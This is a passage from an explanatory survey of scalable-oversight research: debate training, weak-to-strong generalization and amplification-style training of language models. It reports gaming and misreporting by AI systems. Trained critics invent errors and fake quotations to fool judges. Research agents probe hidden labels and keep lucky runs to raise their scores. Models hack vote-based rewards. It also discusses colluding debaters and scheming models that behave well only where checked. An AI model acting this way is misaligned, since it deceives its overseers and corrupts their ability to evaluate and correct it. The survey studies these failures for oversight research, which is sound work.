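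The arguments themselves got worse. In AB, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and claimed that she had misread the problem. In ABA, Alice replied in capital letters and made accusations of her own. The judge still focused more on the mathematics in ABA than in AB, so it seems to have been better informed after hearing both debaters bluster than after hearing only Bob's attack.

In a third test, the prompt told Alice to give a wrong answer and make it convincing. At first she did, though she sometimes wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. As training went on, she stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as with a normal prompt. The same happened under RLAIF without Bob, so the judge's reward was enough to override the prompt. Debate still gave a higher peak and a more reliable judge. With the weakened judge, the researchers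 also told Bob to mislead. He kept inventing errors until the end of training, and the judge kept accepting them, but Alice's accuracy still rose to about the usual level.

This is a mild test because Alice had no lasting aim that conflicted with winning, and solving the problem was probably easier than inventing a convincing mistake. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might keep doing so, or cooperate with Bob. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that two misaligned copies could easily collude to fool the judge, and they hope to start debate training before a model is inclined to do this.

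The researchers also tried simpler remedies for reward hacking. Asking the judge to compare two solutions led to faster hacking than the baseline, and making Alice number her steps lowered her peak accuracy. Debates with a fixed critic and debates that could end in a draw did no better than ordinary RLAIF. Kenton and colleagues therefore considered it essential to train Bob alongside Alice. Their view conflicts with Arcadia's best-of-n results, where a more heavily optimized critic added little.

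In *RLAC*, Wu et al. (2026) also found that trained critics work better than fixed ones. They trained a generator and a critic against each other, which improved the factual accuracy of text and the correctness of code. Their method still relies on verifying some of the output, so the results don't show that a trained critic helps when nobody can check its claims.

A run on a fifth of DeepMind's problems gave another reason to worry about fixed judges. With less data, Alice's mathematics improved much less on new problems, but her ability to win the judge's approval carried over better. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, while each problem needs different mathematics. If so, a model could learn a trick from a few exploitable problems in a large training set and then use it everywhere.

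### Training the protocol with a proof

None of the experiments above used the protocols for which theorems have recently been proved. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with one of these, prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true and the prover looks for a probability that is wrong. The questions came from the QuALITY dataset, and both players were Llama models, mostly with 1 billion parameters. A stronger model checked the final subclaims.

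The estimator was trained to minimize the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability it gives that a subclaim is true, and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever the truth is, so it is a safe but useless strategy. In a sample debate after training, the estimator's answers stayed close to 50 per cent. Its accuracy fluctuated around 60 per cent during training, with no clear improvement.

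The prover did no better. Its average reward stayed mostly negative, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters gave similar results.

Guan and Hou interpret this as a mismatch between incentives and optimization, since a game can have a good equilibrium that ordinary training cannot find. That may be true, but their results don't establish it, because the prover had barely learned anything, good or bad. Measurements of how far it had moved from its starting point stayed almost flat. The main setup updated it only once every five rounds, which allows 20 updates in 100 rounds. Guan and Hou describe the failures as structural, though they also list small models, shallow debates and unreliable feedback among their limitations. They did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

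### Why the results diverge

| Study | Who picks the answer | Use of true answers in training | Limits on the opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | The researchers | To assign sides | Evidence comes from a shared story | Judge 4 points more accurate |
| Wells and colleagues | The proposer | None | 768 tokens per turn | Proposer improves, judge gets worse |
| Kenton and colleagues | Alice | None | 50 to 150 words | Higher accuracy that lasts |
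| Guan and Hou | The experimental setup | A stronger model's verdicts stand in for them | Estimator gives only probabilities | Little learning |

Wells and colleagues used games similar to the DeepMind team's, but the two groups' judges performed very differently. Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems as an explanation. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the questions Wells and colleagues used, and restricting its reasoning to 768 tokens left it room to improve. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find and may do better by bluffing.

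Critique length probably mattered as well. A turn of 768 tokens allows several hundred words, while DeepMind's Bob was limited to 150, and without that limit he fooled the judge too. Measuring how much of the difference the limit explains would require an experiment that changes only the limit.

Arnesen's debaters could bluff less easily than a critic of a mathematical proof, because the judge could rely on quotations from the story. A critic of a proof can claim that a step is missing, and a weak judge may be unable to tell whether it is. The judges in all of these experiments were language models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that people would have responded differently, though they would also have had weaknesses that a trained debater could find.

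### The three hopes of 2018

Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would tell the truth at equilibrium, but the trained critics did not, partly because the rules have changed. In the original game both debaters could give the same answer, and Irving and colleagues counted it as an advantage that "there is no adversary rewarded for fooling the human". In DeepMind's game, Bob receives a reward of 1 − r even when Alice is right, so he benefits from fooling the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this. They compare Bob to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt, and they care only whether Alice's first response is honest and correct. Training against a critic made Alice's answers more accurate in both mathematics experiments, which is encouraging for that narrower aim. But these experiments measured whether final answers were correct, and a model can reach a correct answer through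 faulty reasoning and without being honest about anything else.

The second hope was that self-play would be stable. Kenton and colleagues tested this by pitting versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training against each other. Both improved early on, but Bob seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training and Alice at around 40 per cent. There was no clear sign of the cycles between honesty and lying that had worried Irving and colleagues. To achieve this stability, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's and restricted Bob's critiques to keep him from dominating. The advantage of speaking second had already appeared in the experiment with handwritten digits. With four pixels and no commitment to a digit in advance, the honest player won 68.4 per cent of games when moving second and 51.0 per cent when moving first.

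Irving and colleagues also hoped that systems trained by debate would be no weaker than systems trained without safety measures. The accuracy of DeepMind's debaters peaked 2.6 points below that of the model trained on true answers. That is a demanding comparison, because debate is meant for tasks where nobody has the answers. The usual alternative for such tasks is to train on a judge's approval alone, and debate did better than that, though it improved more slowly because half of every batch went to training Bob. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael had argued that debate would need as much investment as ordinary training from human feedback to be competitive, and that places with large resources might be best able to attempt it. Even with DeepMind's resources, accuracy levelled off below that of the model trained on true answers, and Kenton and colleagues do not yet know why.

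## Weak-to-strong experiments

Debate and amplification both try to improve the supervisor's judgments that a model is trained on. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI instead left the supervisor's faulty judgments as they were and measured how much a more capable model could learn from them. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when the trained model performs better than its supervisor.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) give the example of an AI system that writes a million lines of complicated code. People cannot reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked. In a debate, a second system would point out a flaw small enough for them to check. Burns and colleagues would instead train a model on people's imperfect labels and hope that it learns to recognize code that follows the instructions, rather than code that people think follows them.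 They think this might work because a model able to write such code probably has much of the relevant knowledge already. The labels would only have to draw out that knowledge, which requires less accuracy than teaching it.

### A small model in place of the human

Burns and colleagues tested this idea with a small model in place of the human supervisor. The design resembles sandwiching, but the supervisor gets no help.

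1. They train a small model on true labels for some task, then use it to label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. They train a large pretrained model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could do with perfect supervision.

The performance gap recovered is

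(student − weak performance) / (ceiling − weak performance).

If the small supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 70 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, the student has recovered 10 of 20 points, or 50 per cent. A student that only matches its supervisor scores zero, and a worse one gets a negative score. The measure does not depend on the size of the gap, so a student at 61 per cent also recovers half if its supervisor is at 60 and the ceiling is 62. The 45 per cent that Kenton and colleagues reported for debate training is not comparable, because their baseline was a model trained on a judge's approval.

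### Language tasks, chess and reward modeling

The models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. Burns and colleagues turned 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, into choices between two options. They also had the models predict the best first move in chess puzzles and, using the data behind ChatGPT's reward model, which response people preferred.

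| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | More recovered | A confidence term |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Less recovered | Intermediate models |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change | Extra language training on the same data |

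Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination. But they did worst on reward modeling, the only one of the three tasks that companies use to align chat models. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training from human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

The most successful remedy on language tasks was to reward the student for confidence in its own answers. If the weak label is "false" but the student gives "true" a probability of 90 per cent, ordinary training lowers that probability. Rewarding confidence pushes it back up, so the student can keep disagreeing with its supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the performance gap typically recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

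For chess, Burns and colleagues used bootstrapping. The smallest model labeled examples for a somewhat larger one, which labeled examples for the next, with two intermediate sizes before the final student. This helped because chess students recovered much of the performance gap between supervisor and student when it was small, but little when it was large. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling, since larger gaps had not particularly hurt recovery there.

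For reward modeling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without telling it which responses people had preferred. This raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Since the responses could come from people or stronger models, training on them may have given the student some help that a real supervisor could not.

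### How a student can do better than its labels

Suppose a supervisor marks answers as right or wrong and is correct 70 per cent of the time. If its mistakes are random, no rule predicts them, and the rule that fits the labels best is still the true one. If it instead marks every long answer as right and every short one as wrong, a rule about length fits all of its labels, and a student that learns this rule will repeat every mistake.

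Burns and colleagues tested both extremes on science questions, using simple classifiers built on a language model's internal features. Students trained on labels with random errors became far more accurate than those labels, but students that could reproduce the supervisor's decisions exactly were hardly more accurate than the supervisor. The labels in the main experiments lie between these extremes, because a small model's mistakes have patterns, but those patterns may be hard for a large model to imitate.

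Pretraining makes the student more likely to learn the true rule. A model trained on millions of explanations and corrections probably represents whether an answer is correct, but may not readily represent what a particular small model would say. An untrained network represents neither. The strategy therefore made little sense for the agents imagined in 2018, such as the untrained X of iterated amplification, which had no existing knowledge for poor labels to bring out.

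Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for a simplified network that must find the right direction in a space with d dimensions. A random direction has a correlation of only about 1/√d with the right one, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. If the task is hard enough and the amount of data is proportional to d, a student that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing even from true labels, so it stays worse than any supervisor with a fixed, positive correlation with the right direction.

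In their model, pretraining finds the direction in which unlabeled data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the right one, training on faulty labels pulls the student closer still. Its expected squared distance from the truth after T steps is at most

aᵀD₀ + (1 − aᵀ)D∞,

apart from a term that vanishes as d grows. Here a is slightly below 1, D₀ is the largest starting distance the theorem allows, and D∞ is a lower floor that depends partly on the supervisor's bias. The bound falls from D₀ towards D∞, so the student improves for a while and then levels off.

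Yao and colleagues also followed real models through pretraining, using 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained each version to judge whether responses were helpful or harmless, using labels from a supervisor model of about one billion parameters. The earliest versions, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, gained essentially nothing over the supervisor. Later ones surpassed it and then levelled off. But the researchers trained only a final layer on top of a frozen network, so early versions could not learn features they lacked, and the result is partly a product of the method. They note that other theorists have found weak-to-strong generalization without pretraining under special conditions.

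### Copied mistakes and leaked knowledge

A student trained to match its supervisor may learn to copy the supervisor's errors. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse as they began to fit those errors, all within a single pass through the data. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered 15 more points of the gap on language tasks, but finding that moment requires true labels.

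Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, and that the confidence term reduced copying further. They doubted that this would last, because future models trained on human writing will be very good at predicting what people will say, and so could easily learn to give the answer a person would give. To simulate an extreme case, they included the supervisor's answer in every question, so that the student only had to repeat it. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from around 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent with ordinary training, and from around 80 per cent to 4.6 per cent with the confidence term.

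Human mistakes may also follow different patterns from a small model's. Burns and colleagues created several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error, and the students' results varied widely. Good results with a small model's labels therefore do not guarantee good results with human labels of equal accuracy. To check this, Burns and colleagues suggested having primary-school children supervise today's strongest models.

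Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the pattern of errors matters. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will be both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If they actually match on 91 per cent, their similarity is

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the models' probabilities. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students gained more when they differed more from their supervisors. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) likewise treats similarity between the two models' internal representations as a key influence on the gain. A supervisor with different knowledge can give the student new information,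 so the true ceiling on the student's performance may be higher than what it would reach if trained only on true labels.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make increasingly similar mistakes, which is a problem for plans in which one AI system supervises another. People may differ more from the models they supervise. That difference would help only if the student model does not learn to predict its human supervisors' mistakes, which it can do without being inclined to make them itself.

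The experiments may also be too easy because the knowledge they test was already in the pretraining data. Simple science questions like those Burns and colleagues used almost certainly appear online in some form. With only five examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many tasks as after training on true labels. Knowledge beyond anything people have written down might be much harder to draw out.

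The researchers replied with an experiment on images. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled photographs for students built on DINO, a family of models pretrained on images without labels. The students recovered about half of the gap, so recovering it does not require pretraining on examples of the task being done. But the pictures still contained the objects, which people can recognize, so the experiment doesn't show that weak labels can draw out knowledge that no person has.

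Even after good results on all of these tests, developers would at some point rely on answers that nobody can check. Leike called this a "leap of faith" in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023). A superhuman model would probably recognize when that point had come, and if it had hostile aims, it might well act on them then. Burns and colleagues assumed that pretrained models would have no such aims, but acknowledged that the assumption might be false.

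Ansh Radhakrishnan, in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, suggested that developers train a model on difficult subjects where people can supply good labels, such as cryptography, and rely on it to apply the skill to AI safety research. The model would then have to generalize to a new subject but not to a harder one. This might be easier, but a scheming model could tell the two subjects apart and behave well only where people can check.

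### Later results, including research by AI agents

Burns, Leike and colleagues released their code with *Weak to strong generalization* and announced a $10 million program of research grants. Many later studies try to stop students from learning wrong labels. Discarding labels that look wrong tends to remove the hard questions too, and the student then does poorly on them. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) therefore improves both the labels and the selection of questions. Some models recovered the entire gap on two mathematics benchmarks.

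In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion on the task of predicting which of two chat responses people preferred. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered at most 23 per cent of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

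One of their methods, which recovered 78 per cent, weighs the weak label against the student's own initial opinion. Suppose the student gives response A an 80 per cent chance of being the better one, but the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time on such examples, the chance that A is better is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%.

If the supervisor is right 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 31 per cent. The method estimates the supervisor's reliability for each kind of example, trains the student on the corrected probabilities, and repeats the process with the improved student.

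Another method recovered 93 per cent and depended even less on the supervisor. It searches the student's internal activity for a pattern as consistent as a representation of the better response should be. If the model gives A a 90 per cent chance of beating B, it should give B 10 per cent when their order is reversed. The search does not reveal which end of the pattern means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. The labels also influence which examples the student trains on, but much of the improvement comes from making the student's own answers consistent.

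The agents could not see the true labels, but unlike a real supervisor, they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn how much of the gap they had recovered. Sometimes they abused this by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. They also tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. On programming tasks, some agents ignored both models and ran the code to see whether it worked.

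Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the agents' methods on other data. The best one worked on both mathematics and programming, so its success was not due only to the chat data. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the student's initial opinions were much less accurate. When they tried the method that corrects weak labels on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which could be chance. Sonnet's initial preferences on that data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspected that they had elicited these preferences poorly, since they had asked only for a one-letter choice without reasoning.

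The 97 per cent result shows that a capable student can need very little from its supervisor on a task like this one. But the agents needed a score based on true labels to choose their method, so someone without those labels might not have found it.

### Better labels for a better student

A developer can both improve the labels and help the student do better than them. Radhakrishnan called these "two orthogonal approaches to the same problem" and argued researchers should compare and combine them freely. Leike thought either could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, but he expected to need both.

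Leike proposed collecting human verdicts on debates and using weak-to-strong methods to train the strongest available model to judge new debates. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had also planned to train a judge on human verdicts, but they wanted it to predict what people would decide, whereas Leike's would ideally be right even where those people would be wrong. Leike also proposed having people split a task into its smallest parts and using a reward model trained in the same way to judge each part. A developer could also train a system with weak-to-strong methods and check it with an oversight method such as debate, or the reverse.

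Leike offered a rough guess at how much weak-to-strong training and scalable oversight might each contribute to aligning models with up to 10,000 times the effective pretraining computation of a human-level model. Weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10, and the fact that judging an answer is easier than producing one might cover another factor of 10 to 100. Scalable oversight or other techniques would have to cover the remaining factor of 10 to 100.

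Several groups have combined debate with weak-to-strong training. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two models argue over several rounds about whether an answer to a science question is correct. The weak model reads their final explanations and labels the answer, and the strong model trains on those labels. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had the strong model argue both sides. They trained the weak model on true labels with these arguments as added context, then used its labels to train the strong model. On language tasks from OpenAI's original study, this worked better than the methods they compared it with. Using several weak models together helped them handle long arguments.

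A strong model can help its supervisor in ways other than debate. In *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Li et al., 2025), the strong model writes a small decision tree for each example, and the weak model picks the informative parts and decides on the label. The experiments covered six human preference datasets.

These combinations need a supervisor that can use the help. Burns and colleagues supervised GPT-4 with a model at the level of GPT-2, which could not have followed a debate. Radhakrishnan gave this as the main reason researchers had studied the two strategies separately. Weak-to-strong experiments are most interesting when the supervisor is much weaker than the model it supervises, but a supervisor has to be able to follow instructions before it can judge an argument. Elasky and colleagues later found that debate helped only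 judges above a certain level of ability. People are well above GPT-2's level, so experiments with such small models may understate how much a human supervisor would gain from a debate.

### A descendant or a rival

Burns and colleagues cite both 2018 proposals and address the same problem, but that does not make their method a descendant of either proposal. By that standard, every attempt to supervise stronger systems would be a descendant. A more useful test is whether AI assistance improves the supervisor's judgment before anyone trains on it, and whether the trained system is supposed to match that judgment.

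Debate and amplification meet both criteria. Ordinary weak-to-strong training meets neither, because the supervisor works alone and the student succeeds only by departing from the supervisor's labels where they are wrong. Distillation in iterated amplification tries to reproduce the amplified answers as closely as possible, but a student that did the same with weak labels would recover none of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model. Weak-to-strong generalization is therefore a competing approach to the supervision problem.

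| Method | Does AI help improve the labels? | Should the student match them? | Relation to the 2018 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on weak labels, with or without the confidence term | No | No | Rival |
| Bootstrapping through intermediate sizes | Only by replacing the labeler with a stronger model | No | Rival, though it also advances in steps |
| Labels improved by debate, as in Lang and colleagues | Yes | No | Combination |

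*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) describes the confidence term as an extension of debate, but the resemblance is slight, since the student has no opponent and no judge hears an argument. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, discuss amplification and weak-to-strong training together under scalable oversight because both produce training signals. Grouping them by purpose is reasonable, though Burns and colleagues called their own approach complementary to scalable oversight.

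Bootstrapping is the closest of these methods to amplification, and Burns and colleagues trace the idea partly to Christiano's earlier writing. But it has no amplification step, because each label comes from one model answering alone. Radhakrishnan's proposed combination restores that step by having a person split a task and hand the pieces to a weak model, while a stronger model learns to imitate the pair. Radhakrishnan would add random errors to the pair's answers, hoping the stronger model learns something better than a perfect imitation.

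## Amplification and distillation in the training of current language models

Weak-to-strong training is a rival to the 2018 proposals, but companies now train language models in a way that can sound much like iterated amplification. Developers have a model reason at length before answering, or have several copies work on the same problem, and then train a model on the results. If this counts as amplification, developers now use the proposal routinely.

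The argument for counting it as amplification is that a pretrained model imitates human writing, so asking the model to reason about a question is a little like asking a simulated person to do so. Training on the conclusion is a little like distillation. The main argument against comes from the 2018 paper, which describes another method with the same loop and explains how amplification differs from it.

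### Expert iteration

In expert iteration, the general method behind AlphaGo Zero, a network repeatedly learns to imitate a slow search, called the expert, that the network itself guides. Christiano and colleagues called amplification "very similar" to expert iteration but named one key difference, which is that amplification has no external objective.

| | Expert iteration | Iterated amplification |
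|---|---|---|
| Source of better answers | A search guided by the learner | A person coordinating copies of the learner |
| What makes an answer better | An outside standard, such as the rules of a game | How the person splits the question and combines the subanswers |
| What the person does | Sets the standard before training | Supplies the goal throughout training |

Christiano and colleagues added that with an outside measure of quality, a person would not need to split questions, because an AI could search for whatever scored best. So a training loop counts as amplification only if its objective comes from how a person, or a model of that person's decisions, splits and recombines questions. A loop that uses reinforcement learning can still qualify, since for many important applications they expected to learn a reward from the amplified answers and train the model X to maximize it.

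### Training a model on its own reasoning

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, began with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and questions with known answers.

1. The model reads about ten worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that reached the right answer.
3. Where the model was wrong, the researchers reveal the right answer and have it write reasoning that leads there.
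4. They train a fresh copy of the original model on everything they kept, leaving out the hints, and start again with the new model.

Without the third step, the model would learn nothing from questions it always gets wrong, and progress would stop. The trained model scored 72.5 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. A model 30 times larger, trained to give answers directly, scored 73.0 per cent.

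Zelikman and colleagues named expert iteration as an inspiration and compared their filter to the expert's feedback. Their method is expert iteration by the 2018 test, because the answer key supplies the objective. The filter does not measure the quality of the reasoning. CommonsenseQA offers five options, so a random guess passes the filter one time in five, and in the third step the model justifies an answer it already has.

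Later that year, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, trained a model without using an answer key. They had a 540-billion-parameter Google model answer each training question 32 times, took the most common answer as correct, and trained the model on all the reasoning that led to it. In one example, the model calculates the total for a family that orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees and leaves a 20 per cent tip. Two attempts give $108 and one omits the appetizer and gives $96, so the model is trained on the first two.

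This loop has a recognizable amplification step, voting among several attempts, and a recognizable distillation step, training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model answered 56.5 per cent of the problems correctly with a single attempt and 74.4 per cent with a vote. After training, a single attempt did about as well as the vote had before, and a new vote reached 82.1 per cent.

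It also has no external objective, so it passes the half of the 2018 test that *STaR* fails. But a fixed rule, not a person, combines the answers, and it chooses the most common one. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40 per cent of the time and one wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, a large enough vote picks the wrong answer, and training on it makes the model worse at that question. Huang and colleagues relied on such cases being rare, and found that answers with more votes were more likely to be correct.

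*Semantic Voting* (2025) points out that voting also needs answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two good plans for a transit system will not match word for word, so voting does not extend directly to the tasks that motivated amplification.

### Whether the gains accumulate

Iterated amplification depends on small gains adding up over many rounds. Early studies of voting typically trained for one round, and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) proposed continuing the process with reinforcement learning, rewarding each solution that matches the model's current majority answer. A model can hack this reward by giving the same answer on every attempt, which earns the full reward whether or not the answer is right.

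*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that in longer training with rewards based on a vote among 16 attempts, only a model already specialized in mathematics stayed stable. One small Qwen model's reward on science questions rose sharply, and its performance then fell. A Llama model got worse at mathematics while its reward went up. The mathematics model also collapsed, after about 200 steps, when the researchers rewarded its confidence instead of using the vote.

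Other results are better. *Better, Faster* (2026) describes a self-training method that normally uses known answers. When majority votes replaced those answers, several Qwen models still improved by an average of 6.14 per cent, slightly less than with the known answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unclear when training without labels works.

These loops may be limited because they mostly make a model more consistent at what it can already do. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* calls this sharpening. The model serves as its own verifier, and training makes it immediately produce the answers it would have picked after a compute-intensive search. In a discussion of harsimony's *Bootstrapping Language Models* (2022), gwern argued that the filter limits how far the model can improve. If a filter cannot distinguish very good stories from extremely good ones, training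 stops helping once the filter rates every story equally. In amplification, H was supposed to raise this limit each round by consulting better helpers.

### Reasoning models and checkable answers

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a detailed account of how it trained one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from a pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone. For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code against tests, and gave a further reward for correct formatting. Each solution's reward r then became

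A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and training made solutions with a positive A more likely. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right and only correctness counts, each of those gets about 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the question teaches the model nothing.

R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions per step. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, or to 86.7 per cent when a vote among 16 attempts decided each answer. Reinforcement learning can also help models that have already had a lot of it. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Cognition, describes applying it to such a model. The resulting model scored 42.3 per cent on one of Cognition's programming benchmarks, compared with 30.1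 per cent for Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the same family as the one Cognition started with.

So gains can accumulate, but R1-Zero's objective came from an answer key, and no person helped solve or split up the problems. The loop also lacks the 2018 distillation step, which was meant to make X give the amplified answer immediately. R1-Zero instead learned to take longer over its answers, checking its work and trying alternatives, so getting the better answer still requires the long reasoning.

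R1-Zero also weakens the argument that a model's reasoning stands in for a person's. DeepSeek's researchers skipped the usual training on human demonstrations because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The model's reasoning was often hard to read and switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. A pretrained model may reason somewhat like the people whose writing it was trained on, but rewarding only the final answer does nothing to preserve that similarity.

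The researchers also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, which would be closer to amplification's feedback at every level. They abandoned this because steps were hard to define and to check for correctness, and because the model being trained could easily exploit the model judging them.

### Passing long reasoning to smaller models

DeepSeek used the finished R1 model to generate 800,000 training examples and trained smaller models to imitate them. For comparison, it also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly by reinforcement learning.

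| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 32B, imitating R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 itself | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Imitation took fewer resources and worked much better, though the student stayed below its teacher on all three tests. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported in *O1 Replication Journey* that a 72-billion-parameter model trained on only tens of thousands of examples distilled from OpenAI's o1 models solved 13 of 30 competition problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. They warned that a student trained this way is limited by its teacher's abilities.

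This is distillation without an amplification loop. In the 2018 scheme, the student becomes the helper in the next round and makes the teacher stronger, whereas here the student is a smaller, cheaper product that does not improve the large model. DeepSeek likewise concluded that going beyond human intelligence might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Teams of agents

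A team of AI agents looks more like Amplify^H(X). One copy of a model divides a job into parts, other copies do the parts, and the first combines their work. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) treats splitting tasks and sharing reasoning among agents as ways to improve a model's answers at inference time. A team like this performs only the amplification step unless a model is then trained on the results.

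The coordinating model now does H's job. Christiano and colleagues partly expected this, writing that a very sophisticated X might suggest subquestions itself. But they still wanted the values to come from H, and a coordinating model has its own values. Xu and colleagues found that when GPT-5-mini split questions about deception into subtasks, it lost track of the deception entirely.

Some developers do train on what agents produce. In August, Ornith (2026) announced a family of models that propose new tasks, write scaffolds (the instructions and procedures that guide an agent through a task), and produce solutions for reinforcement learning. This goes further than the 2018 plan because people no longer have to choose the tasks. Whether such a loop has an external objective depends on what scores the solutions. The team of Claude agents that worked on weak-to-strong training had an external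 objective because their score came from true labels.

Another approach gives an agent extra information during training and teaches it to act equally well without that information. This resembles amplification because the agent performs better with help than alone. *ReSAIL* (2026) tests two such methods over repeated cycles on simulated household tasks and finds that repetition does not guarantee that the agent keeps improving. It proposes choosing more carefully which of the agent's steps to learn from.

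### Deep Cogito

In 2025, Deep Cogito, a company in San Francisco, released five models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. The company said in *Cogito v1 Preview* (Deep Cogito, 2025) that it had trained them through "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", a common name for the 2018 method. In its description, amplification uses more computation to reach a better answer, for example through a chain of thought, checking answers or sampling several responses. Distillation then trains the model to produce the improved result itself. The company said it used the method in all domains, not only those with checkable answers such as mathematics and programming.

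The second release followed in July 2025, with models of up to 671 billion parameters. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) explains the method by comparison with AlphaGo. The model should learn to guess where its reasoning would lead without going through it. Deep Cogito also trained the largest model on the quality of the reasoning itself, and reported that the model's chains of thought were 60 per cent shorter than those of an updated DeepSeek-R1. In this respect Deep Cogito's method is closer to the distillation step of 2018 than DeepSeek's.

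AlphaGo's objective came from the rules of Go, but none of Deep Cogito's announcements explains what makes one response better than another on tasks with no checkable answer. The announcements also don't mention people splitting questions into smaller ones, although the second lists human data among its costs. VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models* describes the method as replacing hand-written prompts and fixed teachers with the model's "own evolving insights", which suggests even less human involvement than in the 2018 paper. The blogger Clay compared the first release with that paper in *Personal Interpretation of Cogito Trained with Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA)* and suspected that the company had modified the procedure, because the original did not explain how the models could switch between quick and extended reasoning.

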